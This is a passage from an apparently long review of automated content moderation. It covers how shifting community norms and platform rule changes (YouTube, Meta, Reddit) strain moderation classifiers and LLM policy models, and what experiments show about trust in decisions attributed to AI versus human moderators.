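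The usual benchmarks may not help a platform choose a model that will last. Di Bonaventura and colleagues found negative correlations between the models' rankings on four fixed hate-speech tests and their rankings on the dated posts. All the uncertainty ranges included zero, however, so the safest reading is that a good score on a fixed test is weak evidence of how well a model handles change.

Platforms can also monitor their systems and retrain them when comments change or the model handles them differently. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares each new batch of comments with an older one. It measures changes in wording, attacks on identity groups, the model's uncertainty, the amount of toxicity the model predicts, and the number of toxic comments it misses. If any measure crosses a threshold, DriftGuard retrains part of the model on selected examples, mostly ones the model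 got wrong or was unsure about.

The original model caught 84.5% of toxic comments written later than the training data, and the updated model caught 87.8%. On a different collection, designed to be hard for hate-speech models, the update raised the figure from 71.1% to 85.2%. This larger improvement came from adapting to a new kind of test, so it is weaker evidence of the effect of time.

This monitoring would probably miss the change in Ana's running group. The members still write the same jokes, so the wording, the model's uncertainty and the predicted toxicity do not change. Only the count of missed toxic comments could show that the group now objects, and somebody would have to label recent comments by the new norm to get that count. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that a live platform may not have these labels right away and suggest using delayed reviews or other signals instead. Their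 system also has no alarm for harmless comments that the model wrongly flags. If the group had become more relaxed about insults, the platform could keep removing jokes without triggering an update.

### Communities that change what they tolerate

Norms differ between communities as well as over time. For *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018), Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues studied 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 large Reddit communities between May 2016 and March 2017. They trained a separate classifier on each community's removals, then used all 100 classifiers to predict which communities would have removed each comment.

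Some norms held almost everywhere. Most communities would have removed personal attacks, racist and homophobic abuse, and criticism of the moderators. Other norms held only in groups of communities. Some groups disallowed personal anecdotes, and some removed comments that only said thanks. A few norms were specific to a single community. For example, r/AskScience did not want people to explain new discoveries with high-school science.

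These results are predictions by classifiers that were often wrong, with an average F1 score of 71%. They also cover only one ten-month period, so they show how norms varied between communities but not how they changed. One widely shared norm was against controversial views about Donald Trump, and the 2016 presidential election may well have contributed to it.

A single classifier for all of Reddit could reasonably learn to remove personal attacks, but any one policy it learned for thank-you comments would be wrong in some communities. These differences between communities also make changes in norms harder to detect. If one running group stops tolerating mock insults, the classifier's overall accuracy hardly changes, because the group's comments are such a small part of the platform.

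Many of these norms are not written down. Chandrasekharan and colleagues cite earlier research in which about half of all Reddit communities had no explicit rules, and most of the norms that they found did not match a written rule. In such a community, a change usually reaches the software by a slow route:

1. The running group begins to expect encouragement instead of mock insults.
2. Moderators notice the new expectation and start removing jokes like Ben's.
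3. The platform collects these removals as new labels.
4. Engineers retrain the classifier, which then begins to apply the new norm.

Until the last step, the classifier leaves the jokes up. The new labels may also be misleading, because moderators miss most violations of their norms. They removed only one in twenty Reddit comments that violated widely shared norms in 2016, and one in ten in 2020, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022). At the 2020 rate, moderators would remove 100 of every 1,000 violations. If the engineers labeled every remaining comment as acceptable, they would train the classifier on 900 mislabeled violations.

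Communities eventually write down many of their norms, and then keep editing them. Reddy (2023), in *Studying rule trajectories in reddit communities*, grouped communities by the year they were created and traced their rules through historical snapshots. At least half of the first rules appeared within a year, and they were most often about civility. In most groups, communities added fewer rules as they grew older, but changes to existing rules did not clearly decline. Communities kept adding rules against particular types of content throughout. A platform that gives its software a community's written rules will therefore have to keep updating the software's copy, even for long-established communities.

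### Thirty days under the old norm

A simple example shows how quickly outdated decisions accumulate. A platform makes 1 million decisions a day on borderline posts. A new norm reverses the right decision for 2% of them, and the platform needs 30 days to update its system:

1,000,000 × 0.02 × 30 = 600,000

In a hypothetical example, a platform makes one million moderation decisions a day, and a change in norms affects 2% of them. If the norm changes overnight and the platform updates its system 30 days later, it makes 600,000 of the affected decisions under the old norm. Norms rarely change that quickly, however. If the affected share rises steadily from zero to 2% over the 30 days, it averages 1%, and the total is 300,000.

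Who notices an outdated decision depends on whether people have become more or less tolerant. If they have become less tolerant, the software leaves up posts that they now want removed. The users who wrote those posts receive no notice, and the platform has no removals to review. If people have become more tolerant, the software removes posts that they now accept, and the users who wrote them are likely to notice. A platform that learns about its mistakes mainly from appeals will therefore hear much more about posts it should have left up than about posts it should have removed.

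Of the 30 days, the platform might need 15 to notice the new norm, five to agree on a new rule, and ten to collect labels and retrain the classifier. Using a language model that reads the policy could perhaps cut the last ten days to one, but faster software does not help people notice a change or agree on what to do about it. The total delay would then be 21 days, and the platform would still make 420,000 decisions under the old norm.

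### YouTube's profanity rules

A platform knows the exact date when its own rules change, so it should be easier to keep its software up to date. Users may still resent the resulting decisions, as happened at YouTube. Those decisions concerned the advertising revenue that YouTube shares with people who make videos, rather than the removal of the videos.

Since April 2021, YouTube had let videos with moderate profanity, such as "shit", in the first 30 seconds earn full revenue. In November 2022 it began to treat all profanity alike, according to YouTube's *Upcoming and recent ad guideline updates*. A video could now lose its revenue if it had profanity in the title, in the first seven seconds or "consistently throughout the video". PC Gamer's *YouTube's new profanity rules are punishing creators retroactively, and they're furious* adds "whatever that means" after quoting the last phrase, which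 is indeed vague.

YouTube also applied the new standard to videos uploaded before the change, so creators who had followed the earlier rule lost income from old work. One of them, quoted in The Star's *YouTube is adjusting its moderation policy in response to creator complaints* (2023), complained in a new video and deliberately swore at YouTube once to see whether the company would take away the video's revenue. The video had more than 1.3 million views within five days.

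In March 2023, YouTube admitted that its profanity policy had been stricter than intended and relaxed it. Moderate profanity became acceptable again, and strong profanity in the first seven seconds now limited a video's revenue instead of removing it entirely. YouTube promised to review the affected videos by 10 March. According to Tubefilter's *YouTube has dialed back its controversial monetization policy regarding profanity*, YouTube said it had re-rated old videos because new advertisements keep appearing on them and it wanted their ratings to be "consistent with current policy".

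The third change came in July 2025, when YouTube allowed full revenue for videos with strong profanity in the first seven seconds. It also re-reviewed older videos and restored revenue to some without notifying their creators. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Answers Creator Questions On Profanity Monetization* reports that the company acknowledged gaps in its communication and advised creators to check the status of their videos themselves.

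A 2021 video in which somebody says "shit" in the fifth second would have qualified for full revenue at first, risked losing all of it after November 2022, and qualified again from March 2023, even though nobody had edited it. Each rating could have been correct under the rule in force at the time, but the video's creator would still have had good reason to feel badly treated.

YouTube had a reasonable argument for applying one standard to every advertisement, since advertisers don't care when a video was uploaded. But it could have warned creators and given them time to edit their old videos before applying the stricter rule. Creators reportedly complained about the rule's severity, its wording and its effect on old videos, and they would have had the same reasons to complain if human reviewers had applied it.

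### Meta's hateful-conduct rules

On 7 January 2025, Meta loosened its hate speech policy and renamed it "Hateful Conduct". Among other changes, the new policy expressly allowed users to allege that people are mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation. LGBTQ and civil-rights organisations condemned the change. In April 2025 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily.

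When a platform loosens a rule, a classifier trained under the stricter rule will keep flagging posts that are now allowed. Meta announced that it would require more confidence from its systems before removing a post, and that for less severe violations it would wait for a user to report the post. A platform can make both changes without collecting new labels, but a higher confidence threshold reduces removals of posts that are still forbidden as well as those that are newly allowed.

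Better software would not have satisfied the critics, because they objected to what Meta had decided to allow. A system that applied the new policy perfectly would leave up exactly the posts that worried them. Some users welcomed the looser rules because of what those rules allowed. These reactions are evidence of how strongly people can disagree about a rule, but not of how much anyone trusted the software that enforced it.

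### The duty to tell users

Article 14 of the European Union's DSA requires online services to inform users of any significant change to their terms and conditions. The act's preamble gives a change in the rules on permitted content as an example. The terms must also explain, in clear language, what restrictions the services place on users' content and what tools they use for moderation, including algorithmic decision-making and human review.

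Advance notice would help with complaints like those of the YouTube creators, who could have edited their videos before losing money. YouTube does publish starting dates for some of its other rules. In April 2025, for instance, it announced that stricter age limits on violent scenes in scripted videos would apply from 1 May.

But telling people about a rule does not ensure that they learn it. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that ordinary users find terms of service hard to understand. The duty concerns changes to the terms themselves, so a platform that edits only the internal instructions to its moderation model may have nothing to announce, even if the edit changes which posts it removes.

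### A policy that can change in an afternoon

LLM moderation is the main technical answer to drift because a platform can edit the written policy without retraining a model. Besides OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, Neumann and colleagues mention Meta's Llama Guard, which takes a list of safety categories as input. When a platform changes its own rules, this method can remove most of the delay. It can also help with a new norm once somebody has noticed it and put it into words.

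Palla and colleagues imitated the growth of a policy by adding facts and examples to the instructions in stages. On average, the model became more accurate as the policy became more detailed, but the results for individual categories went up and down. An edit that improves decisions about one kind of content can therefore worsen decisions about another.

*Policy Over Purpose* tests a norm update more directly. The researchers added a statement to the hate-speech policy of Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was not a violation, as a platform might do after a word had changed its meaning. The model's estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 on average for reclaimed uses, as intended, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The model had not become better at telling the two apart, and its F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64 mainly because it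 had become more lenient about slurs in general.

Other models responded differently to added definitions. Google's Gemma 2 corrected more mistakes than it introduced, but most of the verdicts that Meta's Llama 3 changed were wrong. The models also began to repeat words from the definitions in their explanations, even when they reached the opposite verdict. A moderator who read only the explanations might think a model had understood the new rule when it had only repeated its words. These were mostly small or older models, and stronger ones may follow such instructions better, but a platform would still need to test each edit on the model it uses.

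Rewording a guideline can change automated decisions even when the policy is meant to stay the same. YouTube has often revised its advertising guidelines for clarity while stating that the policy and its enforcement haven't changed. Human reviewers can usually keep applying the policy as before. If the guidelines also served as a model's instructions, the new wording might reverse some decisions, as punctuation changes did in the playlist test by Palla and colleagues.

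A platform can check for this by running the old and new versions on the same posts and having people read every post whose verdict changed. Palla and colleagues also suggest recording each change to the instructions and the reason for it. If Ben's comment disappeared the day after an edit, the platform could then find out whether someone had meant to forbid jokes like his.

Easy editing may also encourage platforms to change their rules more often than users can learn them. YouTube updated its advertising guidelines in January, February and March 2026. The February update allowed videos showing 30-round gun magazines to earn revenue, where the previous limit had been 29 rounds. A model can apply the new limit immediately, but a video creator who last read the rules in January would still think the limit was 29.

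Small communities face a different risk, according to Neumann and colleagues. Volunteer moderators learn how their community is changing by enforcing its rules and arguing about difficult cases. If they hand this work to a model, they may become worse at noticing the changes that should lead them to edit its instructions. The running group could fail to realise that its policy needs updating, even though the update would take only a minute.

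### The missing research on trust

There is very little research on how changing norms and rules affect trust. The studies of drift measure accuracy, and the complaints about YouTube and Meta come from people who chose to speak up. In *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues collected 67,545 unique rules and noted that the connection between a community's rules and how its members feel about the way it is run "is not well understood".

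*Shaping Online Dialogue* (2023) follows communities through rule changes over a year and a half. Restricting what people could post surprisingly led to more interaction between users. But the amount of conversation cannot show whether users trust the moderators, because they may talk more when they like a new rule, when they are arguing about it, or when the remaining posts interest them more.

The experiment by Ozanne's team varied how ambiguous a comment was but not the community's norms, so it leaves the question open too.

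A new experiment could test directly whether people lose trust in a moderator that is slow to adapt when a community's norms change. Participants would join a small community, learn what its members tolerate, and then see those norms change. For some participants the moderator would adapt at once, and for others it would follow the old norms for a while. Within each group, half would believe the moderator was a person and half that it was software, but both halves would see the same decisions and delays.

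Human moderators also miss changes in norms and rules and apply old habits, so the software needs to be compared with a person. If participants lost equal trust in both, they would be objecting to the outdated decisions, whichever moderator made them. Only a larger loss of trust in the software would support the idea that people are less forgiving of outdated decisions when a machine makes them.

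## How people judge a decision they are told a machine made

Researchers show everyone the same decision and change only the label naming who made it, to find out whether people object to the decision or to the machine behind it.

Several teams have run versions of this test, with conflicting results. According to the literature review in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024), several studies found that users prefer human decision-makers because people seem better at recognising emotions, while others found that the type of moderator made no significant difference to perceived fairness, transparency or trust.

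### Two beliefs about machines

Most people don't know how a platform's software works, so they judge it partly by what they believe about machines in general. Researchers call this mental shortcut the machine heuristic. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (Molina and Sundar, 2024) describes a positive form, the assumption that machines are more accurate and precise than humans, and a negative form, the assumption that machines cannot make nuanced, subjective judgments.

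The word "automated" under Ben's comment could bring either belief to mind. One member of the running group thinks that software won't favour Ben for being popular. Another thinks that it can't take into account how long Ben and Ana have been teasing each other, and a third may well believe both.

The kind of task also matters. In *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, Lee (2018) described four managerial decisions to participants, some requiring mechanical skills and others human skills, and varied whether a manager or an algorithm made them. For the mechanical tasks, participants found both equally fair and trustworthy, crediting the manager's authority and the algorithm's efficiency and objectivity. For the tasks that required human skills, they thought the algorithm's decisions were less fair than the manager's and trusted them less. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo,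 Bos and Lehmann, 2019) similarly found that people resist algorithms more on tasks they see as subjective.

*Common sense or censorship* (Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to moderation. Spotting a swear word looks like an objective task, because the word is either there or not. Recognising hate speech can require understanding the context and having some empathy with the people it targets, so users might prefer a human to do it.

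By the same reasoning, a reader's beliefs about people and machines are likely to matter more when a comment is ambiguous, because she has to rely on the moderator's judgment. If the comment is plainly abusive, she can check the decision for herself and will probably care little who made it.

A simple formula shows how large the difference could be. Let *c* be how far the reader can settle the case herself, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), and let *r* be her confidence in the moderator's judgment on whatever remains. If the decision fits what she can see for herself, her trust in it is roughly:

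trust = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *r*

The effect of replacing a machine with a person is then:

difference = (1 − *c*) × (*r* for the person − *r* for the machine)

If a reader's confidence is 0.8 in a person and 0.6 in a machine, the difference for a clear insult with *c* = 0.95 is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, which is too small for any survey to detect. For an ambiguous comment with *c* = 0.4, the difference is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, twelve times as large.

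Another reader might have the opposite confidence, 0.6 in a person and 0.8 in a machine. For her, the difference on the ambiguous comment is −0.12. An experiment with equal numbers of both kinds of reader would find an average difference of zero, even though the label changed everyone's trust.

### An ambiguous comment on a simulated network

Ozanne's team tested the prediction about ambiguity. According to the Cornell press release on Newswise, they built a social media site where people posted pictures of food and commented on each other's posts. Nearly 400 participants believed they were testing a new platform, but the other "users" were bots the researchers had programmed.

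Participants logged in at least twice a day for two days. Each day they saw a moderated comment with a link to the harassment policy and a question about whether they agreed with the decision, according to *Human vs. Machine*, a summary by Unitary AI, which sells moderation software. The comment was from one bot to another, so the participants were bystanders.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of six conditions, each pairing a clearly harassing or ambiguously worded comment with one of three labels. One label read "our automated system has flagged this comment as harassment", another attributed the flag to "other users", and the third named no source. After the two days, participants answered a questionnaire.

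Ozanne and colleagues found that participants trusted the decision less, and thought the moderation system was less accountable, when the label named AI rather than other users. Accountability here meant acting in the best interests of all users. The differences were larger for ambiguous comments than for clear ones, as predicted.

The label made no significant difference to perceived fairness or objectivity, or to how well participants felt they understood the process. Neither machine heuristic fully explains these results. If participants had mainly taken the AI label as a sign of impartial precision, they should have rated the system as more objective. If they had taken it as a sign that the machine would miss nuance, they might have rated the moderation as less fair. They apparently doubted the decision without thinking the system had treated anyone unfairly.

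It is clearer that the "other users" label raised trust than that the machine label lowered it. Unitary AI reports that participants trusted AI less than they trusted other users but about as much as an unnamed source. By that account, the machine label did not lower trust compared with having no label. A reader who sees "Other users have flagged this comment" learns that several people in the community objected, which is a reason to believe the verdict, especially when she can't decide for herself. In the press release, however, Ozanne remarks that when there is doubt, people seem to question an AI more than a human or an unknown source.

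The accounts also differ on clear comments. According to the press release, trust was about the same whichever label accompanied a clearly harassing comment. Unitary AI mentions a dependence on ambiguity only for accountability, so the evidence for that dependence is somewhat firmer for accountability than for trust.

The null results on fairness and objectivity need some caution because the groups were small. When researchers compare two groups of *n* people each, they have about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference if its size, in standard deviations, is:

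*d* ≈ 2.8 × √(2/*n*)

Each label had about 132 of the 397 participants, enough to reliably detect an effect of about *d* = 0.34 or larger. A smaller effect on perceived fairness could easily have gone unnoticed. Each of the six combinations of label and comment had only about 66 people, which raises the smallest reliably detectable effect to about *d* = 0.49, so the finding about ambiguous comments is worth repeating with a larger sample.

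*Do You Care Who Flagged This Post?*, an earlier study by Bhandari, Ozanne and other members of the same team, found that participants who had seen a named moderation source were less likely to flag a later harassing comment that nobody had moderated. The researchers suggest that these participants thought their help was unnecessary. Naming any source had this effect, so a platform that identifies its moderator, human or not, may receive fewer reports from users. The effects of naming AI and naming other users differed only indirectly, through what participants thought was normal behaviour on the site.

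### Experiments that found little difference

Molina and Sundar (2022), in *When AI moderates online content*, reached a different overall result with 676 American participants. They told participants they were helping to test a moderation system, gave them definitions of hate speech and suicidal ideation, and showed each person one of four posts. The system had either flagged the post or left it alone. Participants were told that the decision came from AI, a human, or both together.

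The researchers also varied how much participants could see and do. Some saw only the decision, others also saw a list of words the system used to classify posts, and a third group could also suggest words for the list. Three sources, three levels of transparency and two possible decisions made 18 conditions, with about 38 people in each.

On average, participants trusted AI as much as they trusted humans. Their trust in AI depended on which machine heuristic the label brought to mind. It was higher among those who thought of accuracy and objectivity, and lower among those who thought of a machine's inability to judge nuance. These opposite reactions may have cancelled each other out in the average.

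Letting people suggest words increased their trust by giving them a greater sense of control. According to Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content*, participants who added their own terms trusted the AI as much as a human moderator. A word list for Ben's comment might contain "pathetic" and "died". Ana could see from the list that the system had failed to detect the joke, which might lower her trust, but she could also try to correct the system. The experiment measured the effect of being able to contribute, but not whether the contributions improved the system. Trust might therefore increase just as much on a platform that collected suggestions and ignored them, until its users noticed.

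Wang and Kim (2023), in *Content Moderation on Social Media*, studied removals of hate speech with 478 participants. They found no overall difference in trust or acceptance between AI, human and joint moderation. When the notice explained the removal, participants considered joint decisions by humans and AI more trustworthy than decisions by humans alone, and were more willing to accept them. This was true for hate speech against Muslims but not for hate speech against gay people. The study compared many combinations of conditions, so an advantage found for only one target group could be due to chance.

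Gonçalves and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in April 2020, with 2,870 internet users in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal. Each participant saw either a profane post or a hateful one, followed by a notice that a moderator had removed it. The hateful post attacked Mexicans in the American version, Brazilians in the Portuguese one and foreigners in the Dutch one. The moderator was either an employee with a common first name, such as John or Pedro, or an algorithm called ModerHate. Facebook funded the research with an unrestricted gift but took no part in it.

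The researchers expected people to prefer a human moderator more strongly for hate speech than for profanity, but they found no sign of this. On a seven-point trust scale, the human moderator's advantage was 0.04 points larger for hate speech than for profanity, with a standard error of 0.09. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.22, so if the predicted effect exists in this setting, it is small.

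The type of post affected fairness ratings far more than the type of moderator. When the notice gave no reason, people rated the removal of hate speech 0.92 points higher for fairness of outcome than the removal of profanity. Replacing the algorithm with a human changed the rating by 0.02 points. With about 1,435 people for each type of moderator, the formula above gives *d* ≈ 0.10, so this null result is much more informative than those from smaller studies.

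When the notice gave no reason, participants rated the algorithm as more transparent than the human moderator, by 4.90 points to 4.66. When it gave the specific reason, they rated the human slightly higher, by 5.33 to 5.26. The algorithm's name, "ModerHate", may have helped it by hinting at what the software was looking for, whereas the human's name, "John", gave no such clue. When the notice only referred people to the community guidelines, they rated the algorithm's decisions as less fair than the human's by about a quarter of a point.

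*Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation as more legitimate?* describes an experiment with 304 TikTok users in Indonesia and 303 in Pakistan. They judged decisions by algorithms, human moderators, government agencies or civil society organisations about morally, emotionally and politically charged content, which is more divisive than the hateful and profane posts that are often easy to judge. The source of the decision had little direct effect on perceived legitimacy in either country. Agreement with the outcome had the most consistent effect, much as Pan and colleagues (2022) had found among American Facebook users in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*.

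The table compares the five experiments.

| Study | Design | Content | Sources compared | Effect of the machine label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozanne and colleagues | 397 people, two days on a simulated network | Clear or ambiguous harassment | AI, other users, no source named | Less trust and accountability than for other users, mainly for ambiguous comments |
| Molina and Sundar | 676 people, one post each, 18 conditions | Hate speech, suicidal ideation | AI, human, both | No average difference in trust; depended on beliefs about machines |
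| Wang and Kim | 478 people, with or without an explanation | Hate speech against two groups | AI, human, both | No overall difference in trust or acceptance |
| Gonçalves and colleagues | 2,870 people in three countries | Hate speech or profanity | Algorithm, named employee | No overall difference in trust or fairness; more transparent when no reason given |
| TikTok experiment | 607 people in two countries | Morally, emotionally or politically charged posts | Algorithm, human moderators, government, civil society | Little direct effect on legitimacy |

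### Why the results differ

Of these experiments, only the one by Ozanne's team compared an ambiguous comment with a clear one. Gonçalves and colleagues compared two kinds of offence, but they chose one post that people in a trial run had found hateful and another that they had found profane. Participants generally thought it fair to remove these posts. In the formula, *c* was close to 1 for both, so the label should have made little difference whatever people believed about machines. Their result fits the finding by Ozanne's team on clear comments but doesn't test the finding on ambiguous ones.

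Gonçalves and colleagues also point out that their participants saw an algorithm make a correct decision. Earlier research suggests that people judge algorithms more harshly than humans for the same mistake. Participants showed no preference for human moderators after a correct removal, but they might have shown one after a wrongful removal.

The TikTok experiment is harder to reconcile with Ozanne's because its content was meant to be borderline. But a post can divide a country even if no individual is in doubt. Users who are certain that a joke about religion should be removed, and those equally certain that it should stay, all judge the moderator by the result. The machine label can matter more when a reader is unsure of her own opinion. A runner who thinks teasing is harmless will reject the removal of Ben's comment whoever ordered it, while one who can't tell whether Ana's laugh was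 forced may want to know who decided.

The experiment by Ozanne's team applies only in part to disputed posts on real platforms, because many of the AOL users in Barnoy's survey disagreed about what should be allowed rather than about what a comment meant.

The human moderators also differed between the experiments. Ozanne's used a group of fellow users, and Gonçalves's used a single employee. People who trust the running group more than a machine may not also prefer a stranger at a moderation company to a machine, and the stranger is the more likely alternative on a large platform. Gonçalves and colleagues acknowledge that volunteer moderators who know their members might win more trust than either.

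Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, asked 3,000 Americans about hypothetical panels that would decide whether online content was harmfully misleading. Participants considered panels of either experts or ordinary people more legitimate than a generic computer algorithm. Panels of ordinary people could be seen as equally legitimate to expert panels if they were large, politically balanced or representative, and made up of qualified members who discussed the case. The study shows that people value a good panel, but it provides little evidence of how they would rank a single contractor against software, because such a panel is far more elaborate than one contractor working through a queue of posts.

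People may also be more suspicious of AI moderation in general than of a particular decision. *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"* reports an American survey experiment that asked about several uses of AI, including military drones. Moderation that replaced human judgment received the lowest support and trust. The respondents were judging a general policy and saw no specific post or decision. Someone who opposes letting machines replace human moderators might still agree that ModerHate was right to remove the hateful post in Gonçalves's experiment.

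The date of a study could matter too. Gonçalves and colleagues collected their data in 2020, and the experiments by Ozanne's and Molina's teams were published before ChatGPT was released. Participants who read "automated system" then may have imagined a crude word filter, while people who use a chatbot every day might imagine something that can recognise a joke. Gonçalves and colleagues expected attitudes to shift with technology and popular culture. Martel and colleagues mention evidence that people who discussed a conspiracy theory with GPT-4 came away with much more trust in AI. But having a persuasive conversation is very different from losing a post, and people who become familiar with chatbots also learn how they fail.

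### Who trusts a machine more

Molina and Sundar (2024) examined why some people trust an AI's moderation decisions more than others do, apparently using the same 676 participants. Those who distrusted other people tended to trust the AI's decisions more. The researchers think this is because such users see machines as accurate, objective and free from ideological bias, according to Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence*.

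Power users, meaning people experienced with technology, trusted AI moderators less because they believed machines miss the nuances of human language. If greater familiarity with technology has the same effect on others, platforms can't assume distrust will fade as people get used to automated systems. Fear of AI also helped predict which heuristic people would use.

Conservatives in this sample were more likely to trust AI moderation. Molina and Sundar suggest this may be because conservatives distrust the mainstream media and social media companies. But social media companies choose the software, its rules and its thresholds, so a user who trusts the machine because she distrusts the company may be overlooking who controls it.

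*Humans vs. AI* (Araujo, Brosius and colleagues, 2023) analysed a July 2019 survey of 6,643 people in ten European countries. People who trusted institutions more were also more positive about using AI to moderate users and content. The researchers had considered that people might trust automated decisions more if they trust the institutions overseeing them.

These findings are compatible, because distrust of other people and distrust of institutions are different attitudes. One person might welcome the software as a replacement for biased moderators, and another because she expects regulators to control it. Both results are also correlations. Unlike a label, trust can't be assigned at random, so other differences between these groups may explain part of the pattern.

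Molina suggests telling people with a negative view of machines more about human involvement, and people with a positive view more about the AI's accuracy. Sundar, however, wants platforms to warn people about AI's limitations if they trust it too much. A platform would struggle to do both for the same enthusiastic user. The warning seems the better choice, since praising the system's accuracy would raise that user's trust without making its decisions more accurate.

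### When the user is involved

The person who wrote a flagged comment, or the person it insulted, has more reason than a bystander to care whether the moderator understood what happened.

An experiment published in 2026 compared victims of cyberbullying with bystanders. Its 304 participants joined a chat in which a bot posing as a person attacked either them or another supposed user. They then reported the incident, knowing that a human, an AI or both would review the report.

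The AI label strengthened both machine heuristics. It increased participants' willingness to comply with a decision by an estimated 0.09 points by making them think of a machine's objectivity, and reduced it by 0.08 by making them think of a machine's lack of understanding. The two effects almost cancelled out, as in the example of the two readers with opposite beliefs, but here one person could hold both beliefs.

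Victims rated the AI reviewer as more rigid and insensitive than the human one, with average scores of 4.77 and 4.21 on the negative heuristic. Bystanders scored the AI slightly higher on the positive heuristic, but that difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also found no significant interaction between the participant's role and the type of reviewer, so they didn't establish that victims and bystanders react differently, although the pattern is plausible enough to test on a larger sample. A victim reporting abuse is also in a different position from Ben, who would be defending his own comment.

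The best evidence about people in Ben's position comes from Reddit. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) examined almost 11.8 million moderation events from 2021 to 2025 in which a particular user received an explanation for a removal. They compared what users did after hearing from a bot, a moderator's personal account, or the moderation team's shared account. Users could usually tell these accounts apart by their names, which the researchers also used to classify them.

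Zhou and colleagues used each user's later activity to estimate the probability that the user had withdrawn, meaning their posting dropped unusually steeply, and the probability that they had resisted, meaning they continued to have content removed. They counted users as complying to the extent that they did neither, which measures acceptance rather than trust.

Users complied most after removals by bots. They were an estimated 7.2 percentage points less likely to withdraw than after a removal by a personal account, and 8.5 points less likely than after one by a team account. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take an automated removal less personally because it looks like routine rule enforcement. They suspect that users are most likely to withdraw after a removal by a team account because they can't tell whom they are dealing with and see little point in appealing.

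However, bots and people handled very different issues. In the study, about 55% of the bots' explanations concerned account issues, such as a new account or too little "karma" (Reddit's score for past contributions), compared with about 15% of the explanations from personal accounts. Harmful or illegal content was the subject of only 0.5% of the bots' explanations but almost 4% of those from personal accounts. Someone told that their account is too new has little reason to feel misunderstood and can solve the problem by waiting.

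The difference between bots and people persisted within every category of violation, which makes it less likely that the mix of violations explains the whole difference. It was widest for harmful or illegal content. But cases within a category may also differ, because moderators can give a bot the obvious violations and keep the doubtful ones for themselves. Without assigning similar removals to bots and people at random, researchers can't tell how much of the difference comes from whether a bot or a person made the removal.

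Even so, the Reddit data are evidence against a general refusal to accept automated decisions. Bots removed content from millions of users, and most of them kept posting without another removal. They may have accepted a bot's decisions about account age and formatting more readily than they would accept its judgment of a joke, as the research on subjective tasks predicts. Zhou and colleagues did not sort the removals by ambiguity, so they can't show how Ben would have reacted.

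## Whether a fair procedure can make an unwelcome decision acceptable

When users are split over a post, the platform will disappoint some of them whatever it decides. It needs those users to accept the decision anyway, and according to one well-known theory, they will if they think the platform reached it fairly.

Tom Tyler, a psychologist at Yale Law School, developed this theory of procedural justice by studying courts and the police. Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (2022), in *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, summarise its main finding: people judge a procedure separately from its outcome, and they accept an unwelcome outcome more readily if they believe the procedure was fair. They look for four things:

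- **Voice.** Ben can explain that Ana is an old friend and that she laughed.
- **Neutrality.** The platform applies the same rule to everybody's jokes and tells Ben how it applied the rule to his.
- **Respect.** The notice doesn't address him as an abuser.
- **Trustworthy motives.** Ben believes that the platform wants to protect runners from mockery, and isn't just trying to please advertisers.

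According to the theory, these things matter because people take fair treatment as a sign that they belong to a group and have some standing in it. They care less about such signs from strangers, and more about the outcome. Katsaros and colleagues therefore considered it an open question whether the theory would hold on social media, where users may not feel that they and the platform belong to the same community.

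On a more cynical view, people call a moderator legitimate when they agree with its decisions. Both this view and Tyler's predict that people will be content with decisions they agree with, so the useful evidence is about people who disagree. If Tyler is right, they should still think better of a decision when the procedure is good.

### Nine contested posts and four kinds of moderator

Pan and colleagues directly compared the effects of procedure and agreement with the decision in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*. They collected 58 Facebook posts on subjects such as racism, vaccination and electoral fraud, and asked 56 users whether each post should be removed. They chose nine posts that divided these users widely and evenly, three each from the categories of hate speech, misinformation and inciting violence.

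In the main survey, 93 American Facebook users each judged four decisions. For each decision, the researchers randomly chose the post and whether Facebook had supposedly removed it or left it up. They attributed one decision to a paid contractor, one to an algorithm, one to a panel of experts and one to a jury of users. Participants learned only afterwards that none of the decisions was real.

After each decision, participants rated five statements from 1 to 5: that they were satisfied with how the moderator had handled the case, that the moderator could be trusted, that it could be fair and impartial, that Facebook should keep using it, and that it should have the authority to decide. The legitimacy score is the sum of the five ratings and runs from 5 to 25.

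Agreement with the outcome also had five levels. If Facebook had removed the post, participants who strongly favoured removal were at the top of the scale, those with no preference were in the middle, and those who strongly opposed removal were at the bottom. Each step up this scale added about 1.87 points to the legitimacy score. The largest difference between two procedures was 1.81 points, with expert panels scoring higher than algorithms.

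One step of agreement therefore made about as much difference as replacing an algorithm with a panel of experts. But the full scale spans four steps, which together make a difference of about 7.4 points, four times the largest difference between procedures.

The table applies this to different users, using the simpler of the researchers' two models, which assumes that agreement matters equally for every procedure. Each number is the predicted difference from the score a neutral user would give an average procedure.

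| Who decided | User strongly disagrees | User is neutral | User strongly agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | −2.5 | +1.2 | +4.9 |
| Paid contractor | −3.7 | 0.0 | +3.8 |
| Jury of users | −4.3 | −0.6 | +3.2 |
| Algorithm | −4.4 | −0.7 | +3.1 |

Users who strongly agreed with an algorithm rated it much higher than users who strongly disagreed with an expert panel rated the panel, which favours the cynical view. But the first column also partly supports Tyler, since users who disagreed with the decision still rated the experts about 1.8 points above the algorithm.

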